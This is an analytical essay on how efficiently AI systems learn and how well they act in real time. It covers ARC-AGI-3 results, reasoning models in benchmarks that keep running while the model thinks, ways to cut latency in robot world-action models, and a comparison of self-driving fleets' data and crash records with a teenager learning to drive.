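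Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI system doesn't always need enormous experience to learn something new. In one public game, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50. EfficientZero V2, which starts each Atari game with an untrained network, needs 100,000 decisions. Astra had already trained on vastly more text than any person reads, and the test doesn't count that training. The result therefore fits the view that pretraining can prepare a model to learn new things, as evolution and childhood prepare a person, but it doesn't show that the model's training as a whole was efficient.

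Training may also have included practice on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that models had practised on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, which used still, coloured grids. Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours in those puzzles even though its prompt didn't mention the test or its colours. Companies can generate millions of practice puzzles. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to reduce the benefit of such practice, but an action count doesn't measure how many other games a model has played. The human testers had presumably played some video games too.

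The action count also doesn't include computation. Byrnes counted every game AlphaZero played against itself as practice, and by that standard the moves Astra tries in its own simulators would count too.

The price of a run gives a rough idea of how much computation it uses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each success. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, a solved game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to run a 20-watt brain for one attempt costs 0.067 cents. Astra costs about 500,000 times that, but this compares a company's selling price with the cost of energy alone.

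Runs with more reasoning effort sometimes cost less. In the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 to run with reasoning effort set to "none" and $26,098 at the maximum setting, where it also scored much higher.

The games also avoid much of what makes real environments hard to learn. Their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level ends clearly when the player wins. Nothing changes while the model thinks, so the games don't test reaction time. The foundation acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. It hopes to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That test will require systems to come up with new ideas.

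Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI has run two tests of how well the newest models do beyond short games, with mixed results. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, found that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improved over ten playthroughs of a board game almost as much as people did, which no earlier models had done. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

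## Deciding while the world keeps moving

Nothing changes in an ARC-AGI-3 game while the player thinks. Elsewhere the world usually keeps changing, so an action that suited what the agent saw can be wrong by the time it takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake that never stops moving. At step 201 a model chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment. The reply took 824 milliseconds, but the game advanced every 667 milliseconds. By the time the snake turned, it had moved down, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

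The model had reasoned correctly about a position that no longer existed, so more thought would not have saved the snake. Thinking for longer usually improves a decision, but it also makes the observation behind the decision older. Waiting for the next game step or for a motor to respond adds further delay.

### How brains cope with slow signals

Nerves carry signals more slowly than wires, at about 100 metres a second in the fastest fibres and about one in the slowest. A touch on the foot takes roughly 30 milliseconds to reach the brain, and the retina needs tens of milliseconds to turn light into spikes. A person typically takes 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on. In that time, a tennis serve at 50 metres a second travels about half the length of the court.

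Brains make up for some of this delay by predicting. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also seems to use a copy of the command to predict what the body will do and feel. Neuroscientists call this a forward model, and it is a world model with a very short planning horizon. It starts from the last observed state, which is already out of date, applies the commands sent since then, and returns an estimate of the present. For example, when you lift a full cup, your grip tightens as the load increases, rather than after your fingertips feel the cup slip.

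Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, had people tickle themselves through a robot. When a person moved one hand, the robot stroked the palm of the other. The stroke felt least ticklish when it immediately followed the movement, and more ticklish as the researchers added delays of up to a fifth of a second. The person had caused the touch in every case, so the brain apparently predicts when a sensation will arrive as well as what it will be.

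A forward model helps most with predicting the movements of the body and of things that move regularly. It can't predict a ball bouncing off a stone, so responding to a surprise like that still takes the full reaction time.

Deliberation takes time too, and practice can replace it with habit. A habit is a policy, because the situation triggers a response without any comparison of consequences. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed which keys went with some of them. People pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to answer very quickly, because the habitual response was ready sooner than the considered one.

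People also make few choices per second. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorises one of about 4 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. By comparison, each eye sends out roughly 10 million bits a second.

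The estimate counts only the choices that matter for the task. It leaves out the constant small corrections that keep the typist upright and put each finger on the right key, which would add a lot. But it does suggest that a person can act quickly without choosing among many options every second, as long as the few bits they use are the right ones and arrive on time.

### Reasoning models against a running clock

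Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running: Snake, Overcooked (in which two cooks share a kitchen), and a game about crossing a busy road. They measure time in tokens generated by the model, so the results don't depend on server speed. The game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

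A planning agent, built on a DeepSeek reasoning model, could think for many steps before returning a series of moves. With 32,000 tokens per step it scored 0.92, on a scale where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved. With 4,000 it scored 0.05, because it was following plans for positions that had passed. A reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. When the reasoning model was cut off at the end of each step, it scored 0.01, while a model that didn't reason at all scored 0.39.

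The clock in these games was very generous by human standards. On DeepSeek's own servers, 4,000 tokens took about three minutes.

Newer models are faster and far more capable, but they still do much worse when they have to act in real time. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction before the bidding closes. The models received a new screenshot every second. When the clock was paused while they thought, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks at high reasoning effort. In real time, they completed 14% and 24%, respectively. The best model completed 44% in real time.

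Slow servers explain only part of that drop. Tang and colleagues also used a token clock, which counted one second per 64 tokens for every model, and Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored only 30% and 34%. At about 4 bits per token, 64 tokens a second is roughly 250 bits a second, 25 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people. Much of that output is reasoning that the models produce before their first action.

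When the clock was paused, more reasoning effort helped all six models tested this way, but the results were mixed when the clock was running. On the token clock, high effort lowered Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. In real time, it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 16% to 8%.

Ideally, a model would think for as long as the situation allows and then act. In one game of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then rechecked coordinates for 12.5 seconds and lost on time. Models also waited when they should have acted. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra detected a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, waited a second, and crashed. An AI judge sorted 2,326 failed attempts by cause and attributed 41% to timing errors of this general kind, including failures to notice a change. Most of the rest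 were unfinished attempts, mistakes in operating the interface, and other ordinary errors.

People did better than the models at the games but worse than the best model on the web tasks. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them tried each task. They succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model, and in 7.3% of attempts at the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra. These figures give people an average of about 33% over all 50 tasks, below the best model. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The web tasks came with detailed instructions and unfamiliar rules, which people may have needed more time to understand, so quick reactions may give people an advantage only when a task is easy to understand.

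### Fast models that choose badly

One possible way to reduce latency is to use a faster model. Some companies now sell decision models, which score a list of possible actions instead of writing text. Pan and colleagues compared one of these, Jev, with GPT-6.1-sol, a slower reasoning model, on their own test, confusingly called RealtimeBench. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario and Tetris. Models read a text description of the current state, so the test leaves out the delay and errors that processing images would add. While a model computes its next action, its last command stays in effect.

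With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev took about half a second. But a quick answer is only useful if the model can also tell what to do. No model averaged more than 16.62, even though every decision model answered in under a second on average. In Tang and colleagues' test, Jev succeeded in all three of its attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

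### Slowing the world down for Astra

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) isolated the effect of speed in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* by changing how fast the world ran while keeping the model the same. They had AI coding agents write 100 small games and other agents check them for shortcuts that would let a player avoid acting in real time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts. In one game, the player types a code by clicking on keys that keep moving through three-dimensional space. Models could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard.

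Astra, which had finished nearly all of the untimed ARC-AGI-3 games, passed 8% of these games at low reasoning effort and 9% at very high effort, on the hardest of five difficulty levels. The researchers then slowed every clock in the games:

| Speed of the game | Astra, low effort | Astra, very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
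| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

The games, controls and model were the same in every row, so this is strong evidence that most of Astra's failures at normal speed came from acting too late. Extra reasoning also helped much more when the game was paused, adding 17 percentage points compared with one at normal speed.

According to Aggarwal and Welleck, agents like this often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. When the game runs 64 times slower, ten seconds of thinking takes up 0.16 seconds of game time, about as long as a human takes to react. One of the two researchers tried 20 of the games, seeing each for the first time, and passed nine (45%). So with roughly human reaction time, Astra might play these games about as well as a person does, though one person playing 20 games is too small a sample to support a stronger claim.

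Models also fail for reasons other than speed. Astra failed a quarter of the games even when they paused, and with the games slowed 64 times it still scored 18 points below its paused score. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model tested at all five difficulty levels, rose only from 6% to 29.8% with pausing. A written list of rules raised its score on games with unfamiliar controls from 11.3% to 16.2%, so some of its difficulty came from having to discover how the games worked.

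### Computing the next movement during this one

Large models are slow partly because the chip has to read so many parameters from memory on every pass. Robots have the same problem, with less time to spare, and their designers have developed several ways around it.

The problem is especially clear in world-action models. These networks predict the next stretch of video and the robot's movements together, so that the movements match the predicted future. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a model developed at Nvidia from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The team hoped that having learned from internet video how things move would help the network cope better with new places and tasks. In unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, DreamZero got 62.2% of the way through tasks of a kind it had trained on, compared with 27.4%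 for the best rival, which had trained on thousands of hours of robot data. On ten completely new tasks, such as untying shoelaces, DreamZero got 39.5% of the way, compared with 16.3% for the best rival.

But the first version took 5.7 seconds to produce each set of movements, and Ye and colleagues wanted a delay of about 0.2 seconds. This version started from random noise and refined the video and movements together in 16 steps, running the network twice in each step.

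The first change was to let the robot move while the network computes. DreamZero predicts movements in chunks of 48, which the robot carries out at 30 a second, so a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. If the robot stood still during the 5.7 seconds of computing, it would move only 22% of the time. Instead, it carries out one chunk while the network computes the next from the latest camera image, so it keeps moving as long as each computation finishes before the current chunk runs out.

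Chunks make the motion continuous, but they don't make the robot react faster. If something changes just after the network has taken in an image, the robot can't respond until the network has finished that computation and then another. The worst delay is therefore about twice the computing time. At 1.5 seconds per computation, the robot would never have to stop, but it could take three seconds to respond to somebody moving the cup. At 0.15 seconds, the worst delay is about 0.3 seconds, not much slower than a person's reaction.

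Ye and colleagues got down to 0.15 seconds in several steps. The times below follow from the speed-ups they report for Nvidia's GB200 chips.

| Change | Time per chunk | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 seconds | – |
| Do each step's two runs on separate chips | 3.2 seconds | A second chip |
| Reuse earlier results when successive steps hardly differ | 1.1 seconds | A little accuracy |
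| Compile the program and improve the chip's routines | 0.39 seconds | Nothing measurable |
| Use 4-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic | 0.34 seconds | Some precision |
| Retrain the network to manage with one step instead of four | 0.15 seconds | Extra training and slightly worse movements |

The last change needed special training. When the network stops refining early, the imagined video is still full of noise, which spoils the movements that depend on it. The team therefore trained the network to find clean movements while the video was still mostly noise.

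These results also depend on expensive hardware. On the older H100 chips, without the last two changes, the speed-up was 9.6-fold, so each chunk took about 0.6 seconds.

Running a model faster does not improve its predictions. DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each chunk, which stops errors from accumulating across chunks. Within a chunk, its actions closely follow the predicted frames, and most of its failures came from incorrect predictions.

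### A slow planner and a fast controller

DreamZero runs the whole network for every chunk. Much of what it computes, such as where the cup should end up, changes far less often than the position of the hand. *AHA-WAM* (2026) therefore splits the work between two networks. A video network with 5 billion parameters plans 64 steps ahead and updates the plan only occasionally. A smaller network, with about a billion parameters, repeatedly reads the plan and produces the next 16 movements, so one plan can guide several chunks.

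The smaller network takes 41 milliseconds to respond, down from 416 before the team optimised the code. The 41 milliseconds don't include the planner, which runs in the background, so the robot takes longer to respond to a change that calls for a new plan.

The main risk of this design is that the fast network acts on an outdated plan. In simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, an earlier model without the split succeeded 91.8% of the time. Letting the two networks run at their own speeds, without other changes, lowered the success rate to 88.6%. The team fixed this mainly by using the newest camera image to adjust the old plan before the fast network uses it. They also gave the planner a memory of earlier images and, during training, varied how far into a plan each chunk began. The complete system succeeded 92.8% of the time. A version that refines its movements in two steps instead of ten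 responds in 18 milliseconds, but its success rate is 2.6 percentage points lower.

Wen and colleagues did something similar with language models. In their system, AgileThinker, one model reasons without interruption while a second chooses a move at every step, drawing on the current state of the game and whatever reasoning the first has produced so far. In one game of Snake, the reasoning model was still analysing a position several steps old, but it had already identified the nearest apple as a trap, and the second model used that to avoid it. As the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of the reasoning model alone fell to 0.05.

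The method requires running two models at once and deciding how to divide the time between them. The best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 tokens per step in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two games. The method also requires access to the slow model's reasoning, which several of the largest companies don't provide.

### Thinking harder only when it matters

A single network can also vary how much it computes. *RealtimeWAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds up two existing world-action models, FastWAM and OpenWAM, without retraining them. The program starts predicting movements before it has finished processing the camera image, and it reuses earlier results for parts of the image that haven't changed. It also makes a rough prediction of the next movement. If that movement is large, the robot starts at once because it can correct its course later. The program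 refines the prediction further when the movement is small, since the robot is then probably doing something delicate.

The team tested that last idea separately. Two full runs of OpenWAM for every prediction took 55 milliseconds and gave a success rate of 89.6%, while four took 95 milliseconds and gave 93.7%. When the program chose between two and four runs according to the movement, each prediction took 64 milliseconds on average and the success rate was 93.4%. Choosing at random in the same proportions gave only 91.1%, so the rule identified the moments when precision mattered.

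Altogether, the average delay on one graphics card fell from 214 to 24 milliseconds for FastWAM and from 673 to 63 for OpenWAM. Their success rates in simulation fell only slightly, by 0.02 and 0.53 percentage points respectively. The shorter delays didn't help there, presumably because the simulated world stands still while the model computes.

On a real robot, the extra speed made a large difference. Liu and colleagues ran each of five tasks 50 times at each speed, three of them with objects on a conveyor belt moving at a metre a minute. These are the success rates for OpenWAM:

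| Task | About 640 milliseconds | About 65 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug on a rack | 82% | 82% |
| Move a carrot from the belt to a plate | 66% | 96% |
| Move a tennis ball from the belt to a bowl | 16% | 76% |
| Stack three shuttlecocks on the belt | 4% | 68% |
| Catch a rolling can and put it in a bowl | 0% | 32% |

Responding ten times faster made no difference with the mug, which doesn't move. Even a slow belt, moving at a metre a minute, carries an object about 11 millimetres in 640 milliseconds, but only 1 millimetre in 65. Success on the belt was much lower when the delay exceeded about 90 milliseconds. That threshold is specific to this belt and these tasks, and faster objects would presumably require a shorter delay.

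Beyond a certain point, though, other abilities matter more than speed. The model FastWAM responded in 24 milliseconds but averaged 52.8% on the five tasks, while OpenWAM took 65 milliseconds and averaged 70.8%.

### Doing the thinking beforehand

The most drastic remedy is to do all the slow work in advance, as a person does by forming a habit. *W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large video model only during training. A smaller network learns to imitate recorded robot movements while also learning to match part of its internal activity to a compressed version of the video model's. After training, the smaller network controls the robot alone. This is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller or faster network to reproduce what a larger one has learned.

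The finished policy responds in 55 milliseconds, about 21 times faster than a world-action model that still predicts the future before each chunk. On a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the same network trained without the video model.

The small network also lost the ability to predict what will happen, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may do worse with objects that behave in unfamiliar ways or tasks that need longer planning. Hardwick's volunteers had a similar problem with their old keys, because a policy formed in advance can only reflect what its training covered.

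Pan and colleagues distilled slow reasoning into written advice instead of network weights. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, replayed saved moments with the game paused or slowed, and tried other moves. It then wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tested drafts at full speed, and the researchers kept a new set only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and it had improved in all six types of game. Jev still chose every move itself during play. The whole process cost about $24.

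The advice helped only when it was developed through practice. In a single round, advice written only from records of Jev's failures gave a score of 13.08, slightly worse than no advice. The score was 19.35 when GPT-6.1-sol could test its corrections and Jev could try the drafts. This need for practice is a serious limitation outside games, because after a cup falls in a real kitchen, nobody can go back and try a different action. The researchers also wrote separate advice for each type of game and didn't test it on new types.

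Astra came up with its own version of this when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that finds each key by matching small images against the screen and clicks it within 200 milliseconds. For a safe with turning gears, it wrote one that tracks marks on the gears and times the release of a clutch. Astra did the slow reasoning once, while writing the script, which then quickly tracked the screen and acted on it. Astra's pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. Luna, a weaker programmer, improved only from 1% to 5%.

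Such scripts are hard to write when a program can't easily pick out what matters on the screen, or when the model can't predict what it will have to react to. Even with code, Astra passed less than half as many games when they kept running as when they paused.

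## Self-driving cars and robots as a combined test

Driving tests hardware, data and reaction time at once. The network that steers the car has to fit on a computer inside it, learn from recorded or simulated driving, and act while traffic keeps moving. People often compare a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, with companies whose cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

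### Miles and hours

Patel puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. Even 50 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour would be only 1,500 miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions more in simulation. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers while the owner watches the road. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* gives FSD's total as 12 billion miles, and Electrek reports that the fleet was adding about 29 million a day in late April.

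A 16-year-old has also been awake for about 88,000 hours, at 15 hours a day.

| Experience | Miles | Hours at 30 mph | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's driving practice | 600–1,500 | 20–50 | – |
| Waymo, no driver | 271.3 million | 9 million | 100 |
| Waymo, simulated | at least 10 billion | at least 330 million | at least 3,800 |
| Tesla, driver supervising | 12 billion | 400 million | 4,600 |

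Patel says that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's first 16 years of life. That fits Tesla's miles and Waymo's simulated miles, but Waymo's real driverless miles are only about 100 times as much as the teenager's data.

These totals are also a poor measure of how much data the systems needed. Waymo's cars could already drive alone when they covered those 271.3 million miles, which exclude earlier miles with a person at the wheel. Tesla trains on only part of what its fleet records. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, speaks of more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with about 250 lifetimes. At that rate, 1,000 lifetimes is about 880 million miles, less than a tenth of Tesla's total.

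### Safety results

A system that needs a lot of data can still drive well. Over its driverless miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers predicts, or about three instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury came to 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for where the cars drive. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports that other researchers can check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

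Reaction time doesn't seem to limit these cars on city streets. At intersections, where a driver has to respond quickly to crossing traffic, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts.

The results also make the comparison with a teenager less lopsided. At the benchmark rate, a person has an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, or 8,800 hours of driving. Fifty hours of practice is too little to show whether anyone is that safe, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. So some of Waymo's extra data has gone toward making its cars more reliable than a newly licensed driver.

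Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, and its cars have had more trouble on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5. In a separate incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On November 11 the state barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving, and the company paused it nationwide. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, so data from earlier miles may not reflect how the cars drive now, and that remote staff help when the cars run into problems.

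Tesla's results are harder to interpret because FSD's crash rate depends on the supervising driver as well as the software. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called an earlier version of this comparison "marketing puffery". Tesla considers a comparison with its own manually driven cars more valid. On that comparison, Elluswamy claims that cars using FSD travel twice as far between collisions, rather than eight times as far.

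Tesla also runs robotaxis. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla's own figures imply that ordinary drivers would have about four over that distance. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that the robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) with no driver by the end of September. At Waymo's benchmark rate, people would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no such crashes would prove little.

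### The computer in the car

Why do these systems need so much data? The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering suggests that the network in the car is too small. Companies typically run frontier language models on eight chips with 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them. The essay gives Tesla's Hardware 4, the computer in its recent cars, 16 gigabytes. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

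16 gigabytes ÷ 0.5 bytes = 32 billion parameters

If one synapse counts as one parameter, a brain with 150 trillion synapses has 4,700 times as many parameters as a car computer. Smaller networks need more data, and according to the essay, each car computer is likely to have a maximum reliability that no amount of data can raise.

The memory figure may be only half the true amount. SemiAnalysis lists 16 gigabytes but notes that the computer has two chips, and Electrek (2026) gives a total of 32 gigabytes. Even if the total is 32 gigabytes, the brain would have 2,300 times as many synapses as the car had parameters.

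Tesla's older cars provide some evidence for this explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, so about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras. Musk blamed memory bandwidth. A larger network takes longer to read from memory, which slows the car's reactions. At Electrek's figure of 384 gigabytes per second, Hardware 4 would need 83 milliseconds to read a network that filled its 32 gigabytes of memory. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 2.4 metres in that time. Musk says Hardware 3 has an eighth of the bandwidth, so reading the same network, if it fitted at all, would take two thirds of a second, during which the car would travel 19 metres.

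But Tesla has been using far fewer than 32 billion parameters. Yeslak, a vendor's blog, puts its current network at roughly 1 billion and the next version, v15, at 10 billion, which would take up 5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. If these figures are right, Tesla can test much of the benefit of a larger network on the computers it already has. Musk expects the larger network to make unsupervised driving safe, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla now plans to offer unsupervised driving to owners around the second quarter of 2027.

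Waymo's record counts against the idea that networks small enough to run in a car have a low performance ceiling. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on city streets. Waymo distils larger models into the ones in its cars, which may make up for some of their small size. Its cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while Tesla relies on cameras.

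Model size might still explain why these driving systems need so much data. Under the scaling law in an earlier section, a language model of unlimited size could match a small one trained on a very large dataset while using somewhat over a hundred times less data. Nobody has published such a law for these driving systems. If the saving were similar, it would roughly cover the gap between Waymo's real miles and a teenager's waking life, but it would fall far short of the gap between those miles and a teenager's driving practice, which is at least 180,000-fold.

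### What a teenager already knows

That larger gap doesn't matter if the 16 years before the first driving lesson count as training, and the essay argues that they do. It describes people as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". A learner who has never driven past roadworks, for example, still knows what cones are for and why workers in the road don't expect traffic.

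Waymo uses some substitutes for this experience. It treats its detailed maps as a prior, so the computer can focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. It also uses models trained on both images and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

The freeway incidents fit this explanation fairly well. In a construction closure the map is out of date, and the driver has to work out from unfamiliar objects what other people want. But the cause could equally be poor detection of cones, or a planner that gives them too little weight, so I consider the incidents weak evidence for the explanation.

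### Generating events the cars have never met

Rare events are a problem for any system that learns from recordings, because even a huge fleet seldom encounters them. Replaying the few recordings that exist doesn't help much, because the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the original even if the car now brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore trains and tests its software in closed-loop simulation, where other road users react to what the car does.

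The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates simulated driving scenes. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings. An engineer can add snow or an elephant with a text prompt, rearrange the other vehicles, or simulate how a recorded drive would have gone if the car hadn't yielded. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Because Genie 3 learned from much more than driving, the Waymo model can generate scenes that no Waymo has encountered, such as a tornado or a flooded street. Another program, the Critic, searches real and simulated drives for bad driving.

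According to the LessWrong essay, Tesla also trains its software inside a world model built from its fleet's video. Both companies therefore have a learned simulator for their software to practise in, which many researchers say language models lack, but they still use far more driving data than a teenager does. This is good evidence against the view that a learned simulator is the missing part.

This is weaker evidence against world models in general. A generated tornado may look right but behave wrongly, and the error is hard to find without a recording to compare it with. Waymo can presumably generate as many closed freeways as it likes, but its cars still drove into real ones. The companies also use their simulators mainly during training, whereas a person can revise a mental model on the road after a single surprise. Somebody who thinks world models are the missing part could reasonably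 say they meant the kind that can be revised while driving.

### Thirty hours after a childhood

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data, so he proposes a fair comparison. Any existing general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it can use, and then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He rejects in advance the replies that the result would be too big for a car or would take too much computation to train.

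The essay concedes that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge transfers to new situations, but still treats the car's computer as a major obstacle. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is hundreds of times as long as a teenager practices driving but only a fifth of the hours a teenager has been awake.

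How strong is the argument that somebody would have done it already? Suppose a network with 100 trillion parameters watched 18 years of waking life once, at ten frames a second and 256 tokens per frame:

18 years × 365 days × 15 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^8 seconds

3.5 × 10^8 × 10 × 256 ≈ 9 × 10^11 tokens

6 × 10^14 parameters-and-operations × 9 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about half of what GPT-6 Astra's training took. So a company could pay for the experiment now, but hardly anyone could have a few years ago, and nobody has a recording of a whole childhood to use. Aw and colleagues used 868 hours of children's video, which is about 1% of the time a 16-year-old has been awake. The lack of such a driver is therefore only moderate evidence for Byrnes's view so far. It would become stronger evidence if large networks trained on comparable experience kept failing.

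### Robots with people at the controls

A person and a program can control the same robot body. Patel says that people can learn to teleoperate (remotely control) an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm within hours. If a person can do a job through the robot's own cameras and motors, the body can't be what stops the software from doing it.

Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, which Patel says is still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. That is far more than a few hours of teleoperation practice, but a million hours is only about 11 times what a 16-year-old has spent awake. The hours aren't equivalent, because many demonstrations may repeat similar tasks, while a child does something different every few minutes.

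Robots already do narrow jobs well. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, someone would still have to step in about four times an hour on a line that handles 100 parts an hour. The parts and the task also vary little on a production line, so we can't infer from this result how well the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

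Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested something closer to general ability in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower.

I think this is the best evidence here that prior knowledge carries over to controlling a body, since these models learned mostly from other things. They also don't have to fit into 16 gigabytes, so the 39 failures can't come from a small onboard computer. The failures could still come from slow responses or too little experience of physical movement. Reaction time matters for some robot jobs, such as the conveyor-belt tasks described earlier.

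### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Waymo could test the size explanation fairly directly. It uses large models to train the smaller ones that drive its cars, so it could run both through the same simulated road closures, pausing the simulation while the large model computes. If the large model stops at the cones and the small one drives into the closure, the car needs a bigger computer. If both drive in, a bigger computer won't help much.

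Tesla's v15 will be a rougher test, because the network is supposed to grow tenfold while the computer stays the same. A large fall in crashes would support the size explanation only if Tesla also disclosed how much its training data had changed.

A developer could test the importance of prior experience by training two networks of the same size to drive, one starting from random weights and the other already trained on general video and text, and measuring how many hours of driving each needs to reach the same standard. If the earlier training cut the requirement from millions of hours to hundreds, that would suggest that most of the gap came from a lack of general experience. If even a very large network with broad earlier training still needed many thousands of hours, Byrnes's explanation would be much more plausible. A single network that learned in 30 hours would refute it, provided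 that the network used a known algorithm and its earlier training included no driving practice.

An easier measurement would be to count how many examples of a new kind of roadblock a system needs before it handles others of that kind. A person usually needs one example or just an explanation. Waymo had about six months between its two freeway pauses, which wasn't enough for its system to learn to do this.
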